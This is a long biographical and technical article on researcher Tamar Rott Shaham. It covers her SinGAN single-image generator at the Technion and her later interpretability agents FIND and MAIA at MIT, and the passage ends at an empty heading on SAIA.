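# Tamar Rott Shaham: from SinGAN at the Technion to interpretability research at MIT

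## Career, collaborators and stated research aims

Tamar Rott Shaham is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. She began in image processing. During her doctorate at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, she was first author of SinGAN, a system that learns from a single photograph to generate new images like it. SinGAN won the best paper award at the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). In 2022 she moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she and her colleagues built MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments on other AI models and writes explanations of them. The Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot has since recruited her to its faculty.

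### What interpretability research does

A neural network is made of many small units called neurons, each of which responds to an input with a number, its activation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections between neurons, often millions or billions of them, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. No programmer decides what a given neuron should do, so even the people who trained a network usually cannot explain how it arrives at an answer. Rott Shaham's early work centred on generative models, which produce new samples, such as images, that resemble their training data. Much of her later work concerns language models, the neural networks used in chatbots, which are trained to predict text.

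Suppose a neuron in an image model activates strongly whenever a picture contains a dog. A researcher might guess that it detects dogs, but it could equally be responding to fur, or to the grass that dogs tend to stand on. Testing it on a picture of a fur coat, or of a dog on a tiled floor, helps separate these possibilities. These tests show only what the neuron responds to. To find out whether it affects the network's output, the researcher has to replace its activation with the value it takes on another picture and see whether the output changes.

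*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Rott Shaham co-wrote, describes interpretability research as a loop of hypothesis, targeted experiment and revision, with human expertise as the bottleneck. Large networks have far more components than experts can examine. Rott Shaham has spent much of her time since 2022 trying to automate the loop.

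### From the Technion to MIT and Weizmann

The earliest paper listed on Rott Shaham's website is from 2014 and is about aligning images from different kinds of sensor. She finished her BSc at the Technion in 2015 and stayed for a doctorate in the faculty of electrical and computer engineering under Tomer Michaeli, which she completed in 2022. The degree dates come from *Getting into the "mind" of the machine* (2025), the Weizmann Institute's profile of her as a new recruit.

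She interned at Adobe Research in Seattle in the summer of 2019, working with Eli Shechtman, Michaël Gharbi and Richard Zhang. SinGAN won its prize that November. In August 2020 she helped organise a workshop on "deep internal learning" at the European Conference on Computer Vision, where she and Michaeli gave a joint keynote. In September 2022 she joined Antonio Torralba's lab at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) as a postdoctoral fellow. She also sets aside one or two hours a week to mentor students from underrepresented groups, and anyone else who needs it, for free.

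Rott Shaham received a Women Techmakers scholarship from Google in 2019, a research fellowship from Adobe in January 2020, and a Rothschild Fellowship from the foundation Yad Hanadiv in 2021. In 2022 she won a Zuckerman award and the Eric and Wendy Schmidt award for women in the mathematical and computing sciences, both for her postdoctoral years.

Published accounts disagree about some of these dates. The Weizmann Institute mistakenly dates the ICCV award, also known as the Marr Prize, to 2020. Rott Shaham's own news entry for the prize is from November 2019, and SinGAN appeared at that year's conference. Schmidt Sciences, which funds the Schmidt award, gives the year 2019 on its page *Tamar Rott Shaham*, but the page describes her as a postdoctoral fellow at MIT with a PhD from the Technion. She was still a doctoral student in 2019, so Weizmann's date of 2022 for the Schmidt award is much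 more likely.

Around the end of 2025, the Weizmann Institute expected Rott Shaham to join its Department of Computer Science and Applied Mathematics in the fall of 2026, after she completed her fellowship at MIT. The Institute's profile of her, which describes this plan, is dated 1 January 2025, but that is about a year too early. The Institute's magazine index dates the profile 31 December 2025, and *New Scientists 2025-26*, a booklet by Cash, DeRowe and colleagues with the same text about her, mentions events of June 2025 and January 2026. Her absence from the Institute's *Appointments & Promotions*, a list of scientists who began work there in 2025, is consistent with a fall 2026 arrival.

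The profile's list of qualifications has her MIT fellowship ending in 2025, but she must have stayed at MIT longer, because a preprint by Haklay and colleagues dated 23 March 2026 still lists it as her affiliation. The preprint is the latest dated record of where she works, and it does not show whether she took up the Weizmann post in the fall as planned.

### The change of subject

Until she left the Technion, Rott Shaham published almost entirely on making, restoring and compressing images. ML Anthology's list of her conference papers, *Shaham, Tamar Rott*, includes *Visualizing Image Priors* (2016), two 2018 papers on image restoration and image compression, SinGAN (2019), and a fast method for translating one kind of image into another (2021). Her own list adds a few more, including a 2021 paper on a generative model that learns from one short audio recording.

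She published her first papers on the inner workings of neural networks in 2023, within about a year of moving to MIT. One was a workshop paper on how a language model binds variables to their values. Another introduced FIND, a set of test problems for methods that explain networks automatically. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted that paper in September. By the time MAIA followed in April 2024, most of her new work was about explaining models.

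The two subjects overlapped for a while. In December 2022 she and her Technion colleagues released BlendGAN, a follow-up to SinGAN, and their paper on filling in missing parts of images came out at a workshop in June 2023. She kept working with images afterwards. MAIA and a later agent, SAIA, run their experiments on vision models, networks that take pictures as input. She also worked on SketchAgent, which draws and revises sketches in conversation with a user and has more to do with generating images than with explaining networks. The main change was that she began asking how existing models work at MIT, after mostly asking how to build models that produce or repair images well at the Technion.

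### Her reasons for studying models

In making the case for interpretability research, Rott Shaham told the Weizmann Institute that AI models already play a part in decisions about healthcare, finance and national security, and that they solve some problems better and faster than people. Yet researchers do not fully understand how models represent information internally or use it in new situations. She concludes that these gaps limit efforts to improve networks and prevent unwanted outcomes, reduce trust, and can create risk. Her argument is for the field as a whole and does not explain why she herself turned from image processing to interpretability in 2022.

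The step from poor understanding to poor control is the most open to question. Engineers routinely improve networks they can't explain by adding data, retraining, or rewording the instructions. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who include Haklay but not Rott Shaham, acknowledge a growing concern that much interpretability research has had little practical effect. They point to a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They also looked at submissions to a 2025 workshop on turning interpretability into action, and found that for 21.8% of the papers, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough.

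Orgad and colleagues still defend the field. They argue that some failures, such as false statements, biases and vulnerability to inputs designed to fool a model, persist or get worse as models grow. Ordinary testing can detect such a failure without revealing its cause, which leaves engineers to guess at the repair. If Orgad and colleagues are right, Rott Shaham's argument is strongest for diagnosing failures and weaker as a general claim that models must be better understood before they can perform better.

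Rott Shaham places much of her hope in diagnosis. She told the Weizmann Institute that the approach behind her agents might contribute to technologies that find potential failures, hidden biases or unexpected behaviours before a model is deployed. However, Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) and activations. The companies behind the most powerful models often keep these private, so such checks before release would fall largely to the developers themselves or to outsiders they let in.

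On her website, Rott Shaham describes a broader programme of developing tools that automatically discover and explain the internal operations of models, with the aim of using the results to control behaviour, enhance performance and prevent undesired outcomes. She has also suggested that designers could "borrow" useful mechanisms found inside a network. Orgad and colleagues offer a way to judge such aims by asking how precisely a researcher has specified the action that follows from an explanation, and how well the researcher has tested that it works. By this standard, an accurate account of a neuron that changes nobody's decision would not count as progress towards control, though they are careful not to dismiss such work, which may still be good science.

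She is more cautious about claiming to understand neural networks. "The goal isn't to claim complete understanding," she told the Weizmann Institute, but to make the study of these systems "more systematic, rigorous, and scalable". In a booklet from its Department of Resource Development, the institute makes a stronger claim, that her team's AI model reveals "the fundamental structures, logic, and syntax" from which a network's behaviour emerges. Her own words are the better guide to what she thinks she has achieved. She describes a system that generates hypotheses about a network, then tests them by starting experiments and tracking the network's internal operations and outputs. Such a system could still produce partial or wrong explanations.

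Rott Shaham has two plans for taking the methods outside AI. She told the Weizmann Institute that researchers who study brains and those who study artificial networks often face similar difficulties, since both are trying to understand complex systems that learn from data, and that she would like to bring the two perspectives together. In a February 2025 talk at the Technion, *Understanding and Enhancing Deep Neural Networks with Automated Interpretability*, she also named the automation of scientific discovery as a future direction, along with "universal interpretability tools".

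The second plan rests on the idea that an agent that can form and test hypotheses about a neural network might do the same for some other system. But neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. A researcher with access can read every activation, change any one of them and repeat the trial thousands of times with little effort, and no neuroscientist can do that with a living brain. Both plans are still only plans, and none of the papers that ML Anthology lists for her up to 2026 is about biological brains.

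### Collaborators

Michaeli was her main co-author at the Technion, on papers from 2016 to 2023. Tali Dekel joined them for SinGAN. The Weizmann Institute's directory now lists Dekel in the department that recruited Rott Shaham, so the move would make them colleagues. The Adobe internship led to the 2021 paper on image translation, written with Gharbi, Zhang, Shechtman and Michaeli. Idan Kligvasser, another frequent co-author in those years, worked with her and Michaeli on image restoration in 2018 and on BlendGAN in 2022.

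At MIT her closest collaborators on interpretability agents have been Torralba, Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Andreas. Schwettmann and Rott Shaham were joint first authors of FIND and MAIA, which Torralba and Andreas also co-authored. On SAIA, in 2025, Rott Shaham was listed last, after Torralba. Computer scientists usually list the supervisor last, which suggests that she was by then leading projects as well as carrying them out. She had been listed last once before, on a 2022 image-generation paper with Karin Jakoel and Liron Efraim.

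Rott Shaham's studies of language models involve a different, partly overlapping group of collaborators. David Bau and Nikhil Prakash, both of Northeastern University, worked with her on the 2023 paper about variables. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion and his doctoral student Tal Haklay joined them for a paper published in 2024 on how further training affects a language model's internal mechanisms. Prakash, Belinkov, Bau and Rott Shaham worked together again on a 2026 paper about how language models keep track of beliefs.

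Bau had already linked the two groups as a co-author of FIND. They collaborated more fully in March 2026, when Haklay, Prakash and Belinkov wrote a preprint with Rott Shaham, Torralba and Andreas on how evaluations of interpretability agents can mislead. The last three had helped build MAIA, one such agent, so they know the technology well and have a stake in the outcome.

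## Doctoral research on image processing and SinGAN

At the Technion, Rott Shaham and Michaeli began with two standard image-processing tasks, cleaning up noisy pictures and compressing large ones. Programs for such tasks rely on an image prior, a set of assumptions about what photographs usually look like. Different programs may use different assumptions, such as that small patches recur across a picture or that brightness changes little between neighbouring pixels. In *Visualizing Image Priors* (2016), Rott Shaham and Michaeli asked which shapes each prior favours.

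Rott Shaham and Michaeli ran a denoising program on a clean picture, measured how it had shifted the shapes, bent the original picture to match, and repeated this 50 times. The shapes that survive are the ones the program leaves unchanged. They found that a prior called fields of experts favoured horizontal and vertical edges, which nobody had reported as far as they knew. To check this, they added noise to squares, and the model restored an upright square significantly better than a tilted one. Another prior trained on the same photographs had a much weaker bias, so the bias probably came from the model rather than the photographs. This is the doctoral paper closest to her later interpretability research, because she and Michaeli formed a hypothesis about a model by watching what it did to pictures, then tested it in a separate experiment.

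They next asked whether compression programs waste space on recording the exact position of every fine detail. People hardly notice if a thread moves by a pixel or two, but standard error measures penalise the shift heavily. In *Deformation Aware Image Compression*, Rott Shaham and Michaeli (2018) warped each picture slightly so that it would compress better. In a test on 24 photographs, viewers preferred the warped versions to ordinary JPEG 2000 files 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the compression ratio. For ordinary JPEG the figure was 57% to 62%, though the warped files were about 5% larger. With newer formats such as WebP, the gain was moderate and sometimes invisible.

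In *xUnit*, Kligvasser, Rott Shaham and Michaeli (2018) asked whether image-restoration networks could be smaller. Most networks compute a neuron's activation from one position in the image at a time. *xUnit* replaces this step with a learned function that also uses neighbouring positions. The resulting denoising network had 303,000 parameters, against 555,000 in the baseline, and its accuracy was within 0.03 decibels of the baseline's. The new step needs more computation than the one it replaces, so the reduction in running time is smaller than the reduction in parameters.

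### Learning from one photograph

SinGAN, which won the Marr Prize, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers, called noise, into an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and scores how real each looks. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart and adjusting the generator so that its images score as real. By 2019 GANs could produce convincing images of faces or bedrooms, but only after training on large collections of such images.

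A GAN trained on a single picture can memorise it and produce copies. One way to avoid this is to treat the picture's small overlapping patches as separate training examples. Researchers had already done this for textures, but their models failed on ordinary scenes because a small patch carries no information about where the sky belongs. Another single-image GAN, InGAN, could change the proportions of an existing picture but did not create new ones from noise. *SinGAN* (Rott Shaham, Dekel and Michaeli, 2019) extended the patch approach to ordinary scenes by learning patches at many sizes, from half the height of the scene down to its finest detail.

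### How SinGAN works

SinGAN first makes a pyramid of smaller and smaller copies of the training photograph. The shorter side of the smallest copy is always 25 pixels long, the longer side of the largest is usually 250, and each copy is about 4/3 the size of the next smaller one. For a square photograph, going from 25 to 250 pixels takes eight steps, since (4/3)⁸ is almost exactly 10. This gives nine scales, with sides of roughly 25, 33, 44, 59, 79, 105, 141, 187 and 250 pixels.

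Each scale has its own small generator and discriminator, and every discriminator evaluates patches of 11 by 11 pixels. On the 25-pixel copy, a patch spans 44% of the width and can include both sky and ground, so the generator at this scale learns the layout of the scene. On the 250-pixel copy, a patch spans only 4.4% of the width, which leaves room only for texture. When Rott Shaham and colleagues trained SinGAN with fewer scales, it captured textures but not the layout.

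To make a new image, the coarsest generator turns noise into a tiny picture. Every later generator enlarges the picture it receives, adds fresh noise and fills in missing detail. If the scales run from *N* (the coarsest) down to 0 (the finest), the step at scale *n* is

$$\tilde{x}_n = (\tilde{x}_{n+1})\uparrow^r + \,\psi_n\big(z_n + (\tilde{x}_{n+1})\uparrow^r\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{n+1}$ is the picture from the coarser scale, $\uparrow^r$ enlarges it by the factor $r$ (about 4/3), $z_n$ is the noise, and $\psi_n$ is a five-layer network. The equation adds the network's output to the enlarged picture, so the network has to supply only the missing detail. Its layers apply the same small filters at every position, so a wider noise input produces a wider picture without further training.

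Training also runs from coarse to fine. SinGAN trains the GAN at the coarsest scale, freezes it, and moves on to the next. At each scale it solves

$$\min_{G_n}\max_{D_n}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(G_n, D_n) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(G_n)$$

where $G_n$ is the generator and $D_n$ the discriminator. The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ averages the discriminator's verdict over all patches, and it pushes the generator towards patches that resemble those of the real copy. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ reserves one particular input, a fixed noise pattern at the coarsest scale and zeros at all the others, and penalises the generator by the squared error if this input does not reproduce the training photograph. The weight $\alpha$ is normally 10.

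SinGAN also uses the reconstruction to decide how much noise to add. When the enlarged reconstruction differs a lot from the real copy, SinGAN adds stronger noise because much detail is missing. Training on a 256×256-pixel image took about 30 minutes on a graphics card of the time, and generating a new image took well under a second.

Later researchers found that parts of this method were unnecessary. *Training End-to-end Single Image Generators without GANs* (2020) reports comparable results from training SinGAN with noise only at the coarsest scale. The variety in SinGAN's output seems to come mainly from the coarse scales, where the layout is not yet fixed.

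### Tests of realism

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested SinGAN's images on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They ran four tests with 50 participants each, showing each image or pair for one second. In two tests, participants saw a generated image beside the real photograph it was based on and picked the fake. In the other two, they saw one image at a time and judged whether it was real. A score of 50% would mean that participants could not tell generated images from real ones.

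When generation started from the coarsest scale, SinGAN's samples fooled viewers 21.45% of the time when shown beside the real photograph and 42.9% of the time when shown alone. Starting from the next scale, which keeps the photograph's overall layout and varies only the smaller features, raised the rates to 30.45% and 47.04% but made the samples less varied. The average variation in a pixel across 100 samples, relative to the variation within the photograph, fell from 0.5 to 0.35.

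When viewers could compare a fake with the original, they caught the most varied fakes nearly four times in five, even at a glance. The paper's summary, that people commonly mistake the samples for real images, fits the tests without the original much better. The choice of photographs also made the fakes harder to spot, because all of them showed mountains, hills, deserts or sky, and a ridge or a cloud can take almost any shape and still look right.

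The paper also introduced a numerical measure, the single-image Fréchet inception distance (SIFID). The ordinary Fréchet inception distance compares a large set of real images with a large set of generated ones, using the activations of Inception, an image-recognition network. SIFID needs only one image of each kind. It takes activations from an early layer of Inception, where each location in an image has its own list of numbers, and summarises all the locations by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together. For a real image $X$ and a generated image $Y$, the distance is

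$$\|\mu_X-\mu_Y\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_X+\Sigma_Y-2(\Sigma_X\Sigma_Y)^{1/2}\big)$$

A low SIFID value means that the two images contain similar patches. SinGAN averaged 0.09 when generation started at the coarsest scale and 0.05 when it started at the next. Images with lower scores tended to fool viewers more often, but the correlation was moderate when the real photograph was shown alongside (about −0.55) and weak when it was not (−0.22 and −0.34). These correlations are weaker than the high agreement with human judgement that the paper reports. SIFID also does not penalise copying, so an exact copy of the training photograph would get a perfect score of zero.

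### Failures and uses

SinGAN does badly when a picture has one large object whose parts must stay in place. When it starts from the coarsest scale, it could make a zebra look unrealistic, and Rott Shaham and colleagues describe its faces as "extremely distorted". Starting from a finer scale keeps the face intact but changes only details such as the shape of the eyes or the texture of the skin. SinGAN also trains on only one photograph, so if that photograph shows a single dog, it will not generate other breeds.

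To edit an image, the user feeds an altered picture into one of the scales, and the remaining generators fill in the detail. They can only produce patches like those in the training photograph, so a horse passed through a model of a zebra comes out with stripes. Rott Shaham and colleagues used this method to turn clip art into photographs, blend pasted objects into a background, rearrange a scene and sharpen a small image. They also made short animations by changing the noise gradually. Clip art worked less well when the training photograph was heavily textured, because the generators had not been trained on smooth areas of colour, though a short extra round of training helped. In sharpening, SinGAN invented plausible detail more than it recovered the real detail. In a test on 100 photographs, its results scored almost as well for natural appearance as those of SRGAN, a network trained on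 a large collection, but were further from the true pixel values than the results of three of the four rival methods.

### Sound, speed and blending

*Catch-A-Waveform* (Greshler, Rott Shaham and Michaeli, 2021) applied the pyramid to sound, with different sampling rates in place of image sizes. The coarsest level produces the low frequencies and the overall structure, and each finer level adds a band of higher frequencies. About 20 seconds of a saxophone solo were enough to generate new improvisations in a similar style. Listeners often could not tell generated clips from real ones, but they were nearly as bad (47.88% confusion) at spotting clips that the researchers had spliced together from the original, so a listening test cannot rule out copying. To check for copying, Greshler and colleagues compared short segments of the output with the recording and found that the model often combined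 frequencies from several moments.

The method did well at repairing recordings. Greshler and colleagues cut three-quarters of a second from 12-second clips of rock songs and trained a separate model on the rest of each clip. In 55.3% of comparisons, listeners preferred these repairs to those of a system trained on about eight hours of music. But training on a 25-second clip took about ten hours, and the model learned neither language nor long-range harmony. It also worked less well with high-pitched voices and echoing rooms.

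In her work with Adobe, which grew out of the internship, she returned to training on sets of images. The work dealt with image translation, such as turning a diagram that marks roads, cars and buildings into a realistic street scene. In *Spatially-Adaptive Pixelwise Networks for Fast Image Translation*, Rott Shaham, Gharbi and colleagues (2021) used a large network to analyse a shrunken copy of the input and set the parameters of tiny networks. These then coloured each full-resolution pixel separately. The system produced a 1024-pixel square image in 35 milliseconds, up to 18 times faster than the baselines. Viewers saw no loss of quality at speed-ups of up to ten times. At 18 times, they found its images slightly worse than the slowest baseline's on street scenes but better on building façades.

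She returned to single images with *BlendGAN* (Kligvasser, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2022), which trained one model on several photographs at once so that it could morph one into another or combine the structure of one with the texture of another. Her publication list also includes a 2023 paper, with Michaeli and others, on using GANs to lay out furniture in rooms.

### What replaced SinGAN

Other researchers first tried to improve or simplify SinGAN. In *Improved Techniques for Training Single-Image GANs*, Hinz, Fisher and colleagues (2020) trained several scales together and needed fewer of them. In *Drop the GAN*, Granot, Feinstein and colleagues (2021) kept the random coarse start but replaced the networks with a search for the best-matching patches in the photograph. They reported that their method was much faster than single-image GANs and produced much better images.

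The larger change was the move to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate new ones by cleaning up pure noise step by step. In *SinDiffusion*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) called SinGAN "groundbreaking" but argued that small errors at its coarse scales build up into visible flaws. They trained one diffusion model at a single scale. On the 50 landscapes from SinGAN's evaluation, it had a better SIFID score than SinGAN (0.06 against 0.09) and produced more varied samples, and 20 volunteers preferred its images 65% of the time.

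Wang and colleagues also showed that SIFID can be misleading. When they increased the share of the image their network processed at once from 36% to 74%, the score improved from 0.11 to 0.08, but the network had started to memorise the photograph, and a measure of how different its samples look fell from 0.432 to 0.032.

Michaeli's own group kept the pyramid in *SinDDM* (Kulikov, Yadin and colleagues, 2022) and trained a single diffusion network for all the scales. Users could steer it with text, which they could not do with SinGAN. Wang and colleagues had found that a pyramid of diffusion models, with a separate model at each scale, did far worse than their single-scale design. Kulikov and colleagues found that sharing one network gave better images, so the weakness may lie in the separate models rather than the pyramid. Training took about seven hours per image.

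In *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models*, Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell (2026) then removed the need for training. Because one photograph contains a limited number of patches, they could calculate the best estimate of a noisy patch by averaging the photograph's patches, giving the closest matches the most weight. Their method still works from coarse to fine. They compared it with earlier methods on 15 images, timing them all on the same type of graphics card. GPNN is the patch search from *Drop the GAN*.

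| Method | SIFID (lower is better) | Variety (higher is better) | Training, hours | Generation, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinGAN | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| GPNN | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0 | 2.62 |
| SinDDM | 0.48 | 0.36 | 10.0 | 1.60 |
| SinDiffusion | 0.31 | 0.41 | 5.4 | 14.25 |
| Training-free diffusion | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0 | 4.49 |

SinGAN has a better SIFID score than every diffusion model in the table, including SinDiffusion, whereas Wang and colleagues found that SinDiffusion scored better than SinGAN. The two teams used different photographs, and scores vary widely from image to image, so neither ranking is reliable. GPNN has the best score in the table, but Qiu and colleagues found that it often produced near-copies of the input. The evidence is stronger that the diffusion models produce more varied images and that SinGAN, once trained, is still by far the fastest.

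For general image generation, diffusion models trained on huge collections have overtaken all of these methods. Single-image models remain useful when the output has to keep the detailed look of one particular picture. Qiu and colleagues asked Google's Nano Banana Pro, a large image model, to combine the structure of one image with the style of another, and it preserved neither the structure nor the patches of the style image. Researchers are still developing single-image models. *StructDiff* (2026) presents a single-scale diffusion model that adapts how much of the image it processes at once, and *FRPSS* (September 2026), a paper on another single-image method, still cites SinGAN.

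## AI agents that run interpretability experiments: FIND, MAIA and SAIA

When Rott Shaham arrived at MIT in 2022, Torralba's group had just published MILAN, a program that describes a neuron in an image network by captioning the pictures that activate it most strongly. MILAN works in one pass and runs no tests, so it cannot determine whether a neuron responds to a dog or to the grass the dog stands on. Rott Shaham and her colleagues replaced the single pass with interpretability agents that run experiments before giving an explanation.

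### FIND: black boxes with known answers

Explanations of real neurons are hard to check because the correct answer is usually unknown. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore made more than 2,000 artificial functions whose behaviour they already knew. An agent can send inputs to a function and read the outputs, but it cannot see the code. The researchers then compare the agent's explanation with the function's known behaviour.

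A thousand of the functions work on numbers and another thousand on strings of letters, for instance by changing the last letter of a word and then reversing the word. Two hundred more imitate a neuron by scoring, from 0 to 1, how closely a word relates to one or two hidden concepts, such as plants. The rest look up facts, such as the capital of a country. Many functions include a complication, such as random noise or missing answers for every country in South America.

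GPT-4 was the best of the four language models that Schwettmann and colleagues tried as agents. Given a function with the hidden concept "road transport", it began with everyday words and got a high score only for "car" (0.98). It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" also scored 0.98 and "bicycle" 0.41, while "airplane" and "boat" scored almost nothing, and GPT-4 correctly concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles. It did worse on a numerical function that falls steeply from 9.7 to 0.7 at around *x* = 6. Although GPT-4 measured every whole number from −50 to 50, it placed the fall between −6 and 0.

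GPT-4 wrote code that closely reproduced the outputs of 33% of the numerical functions. Its code for the string functions was exactly right 23% of the time, but its descriptions of the same functions in words succeeded 82% of the time when a second language model judged them. The judge only had to pick which of three examples fitted the description, so a vague description could pass, and guessing would score about 33%.

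On the concept and fact functions, Schwettmann and colleagues also tested what happened when they gave GPT-4 some example inputs to start from:

| Hidden rule | Experiments only | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Fact | 78% | 74% | 92% |

For concepts, the examples improved the results, but further experiments added nothing. GPT-4 tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders. The examples came from a list that people had compiled, and two in every set were related to the answer, so they were a strong hint. For facts, experiments helped because the agent could look for exceptions that the examples missed.

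Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Rott Shaham said that the agents often missed finer details, probably because they sampled too little where a function was noisy or irregular. In the numerical example, GPT-4 sampled the right region but misread the results, which suggests a second cause. Both problems occurred in models from 2023, and far stronger models are now available.

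### How MAIA works

MAIA applies the same idea to real image networks. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built it on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures as well as text. A user asks a question in plain English, such as what a particular neuron responds to. MAIA writes a short Python program, which returns pictures and activations when run. It then revises its list of hypotheses and writes another program to test them, repeating this until it produces a final description and a short label.

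MAIA's programs can use several tools. One searches ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the 15 that activate the neuron most strongly, and highlights the part of each that activates it. Others generate pictures from a text prompt or edit a picture according to an instruction. MAIA can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the results. This copy is not given the earlier experiments, so MAIA's current hypothesis cannot influence its description. A log stores results for later experiments.

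In one experiment, the 15 photographs showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations and generated pictures to test each one separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the neuron's activation, which supported the necktie hypothesis. MAIA can also put a bow tie on a pet and on a child to check whether the response depends on the wearer.

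Rott Shaham said in MIT CSAIL's July 2024 article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that this approach finds the specific cause of a neuron's activity, "much like a real scientific experiment". This fairly describes how MAIA tests what activates a neuron, but such tests don't show how the neuron affects the network's output.

### Testing MAIA's descriptions

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three image networks. ResNet-152 sorts photographs into categories, DINO learned from pictures without labels, and CLIP matches pictures to text. The team compared MAIA with MILAN and with eight interpretability researchers, who used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the neurons.

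The researchers scored each label by testing whether it predicted the neuron's response to new pictures. For each neuron, GPT-4 used the labels from MAIA, MILAN and the experts to write prompts for pictures, some related to a label and some not, and all the prompts went into one pool. Another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator turned these into pictures, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them. The shared pool penalises incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to both trains and dogs but a label mentions only trains, GPT-4 may pick a prompt for a dog as one that doesn't fit the label, and the resulting picture will still activate the neuron.

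The table gives the average activation on the pictures that fitted each label. Higher is better, but the scale differs between networks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect, another automatic labelling method, is less clear. A good label should also make it possible to pick unrelated pictures that barely activate the neuron, and CLIP-Dissect's labels did this better on two of the networks. The gap in activation between pictures that fit the label and unrelated ones was 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.17 for MAIA on ResNet-152, and 1.81 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.66 for MAIA on CLIP. MAIA had a large lead only on DINO.

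Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA's labels are often on par with the experts'. In another of their tests, though, the experts' labels did better than MAIA's. Participants read a label and chose which of four sets of real photographs activated the neuron. Guessing would score 25%. On ResNet-152, participants were right 79% of the time with MAIA's labels, 66% with MILAN's and 85% with the experts'. The experts' lead over MAIA was smaller on CLIP (70% against 65%) and larger on DINO (81% against 67%).

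These neurons have no known correct labels, so the team also built 85 synthetic neurons from programs that find named objects in pictures. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, or to one only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and picked the description closer to the label. They chose MAIA's description over MILAN's 73% of the time and over the experts' 53% of the time. They chose the experts' over MILAN's 83% of the time.

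MAIA described these neurons about as well as the experts did. But the researchers could only build synthetic neurons for concepts that the object-finding programs recognise, so every synthetic neuron can be described in a few words. They could not imitate neurons that detect edges, or ones that respond to a pattern of spokes in both flowers and bicycle wheels. Real networks contain both kinds, and MAIA's score on synthetic neurons does not show how well it would describe them.

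### Removing misleading features and looking for bias

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested whether MAIA's findings could improve a network. They trained a small classifier on computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds, each paired with a particular background, such as snow or a beach. A network can learn to recognise the background instead of the dog. When the researchers changed the pairings in the test pictures, the classifier was right only 73.1% of the time.

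They chose the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the last layer and had MAIA test each one on different breeds and backgrounds. MAIA kept 22 that seemed to respond to a single breed whatever the background. With a new final step trained on these neurons alone, accuracy rose to 83.7%. Using all 50 gave 77.9%, and a standard statistical method that also kept 22 gave 75.7%, so MAIA's choice of neurons mattered as well as their number. The same statistical method reached 86.5% when the researchers trained it on a small set of pictures that lacked the misleading pairings, but MAIA had no access to those pictures.

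This is the most practical result in the paper, because an explanation led to a specific change that worked. The conditions were favourable, though. MAIA's instructions were to look for neurons that depended on something other than the dog, and they listed the breeds and backgrounds but not the pairings. MAIA's image generator was also a slightly later version of the one that had made the training pictures, so its test pictures probably resembled them, and real photographs would be a harder test.

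In a separate experiment, MAIA looked for biases in how ResNet-152 recognises ImageNet categories. It found, for example, that the network was likely to misclassify black Labradors, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones. For other categories, such as flagpoles, MAIA sometimes found no difference. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this work exploratory and did not measure how often MAIA's findings were right.

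### Where MAIA needed human help

MAIA sometimes stopped too early. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the 15 photographs. It then gave the neuron an overly specific label based on that picture, without testing other pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. They also warned that failing to find a problem does not mean there is none.

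The image tools caused errors too. The generator might draw a flag even when asked for a flagpole without one, and the editor sometimes changed the wrong object. MAIA did better with DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator. MAIA also depended heavily on GPT-4V. When the team replaced it with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the output once included an activation for a picture of a cat that Gemini had never generated.

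Because of these limits, MAIA falls short of the goal Rott Shaham described to MIT CSAIL, to "create an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". She also said a natural next step for her lab would be to run similar experiments on human perception, with the agent designing the pictures that people look at.

### SAIA: an agent that tests its own conclusions

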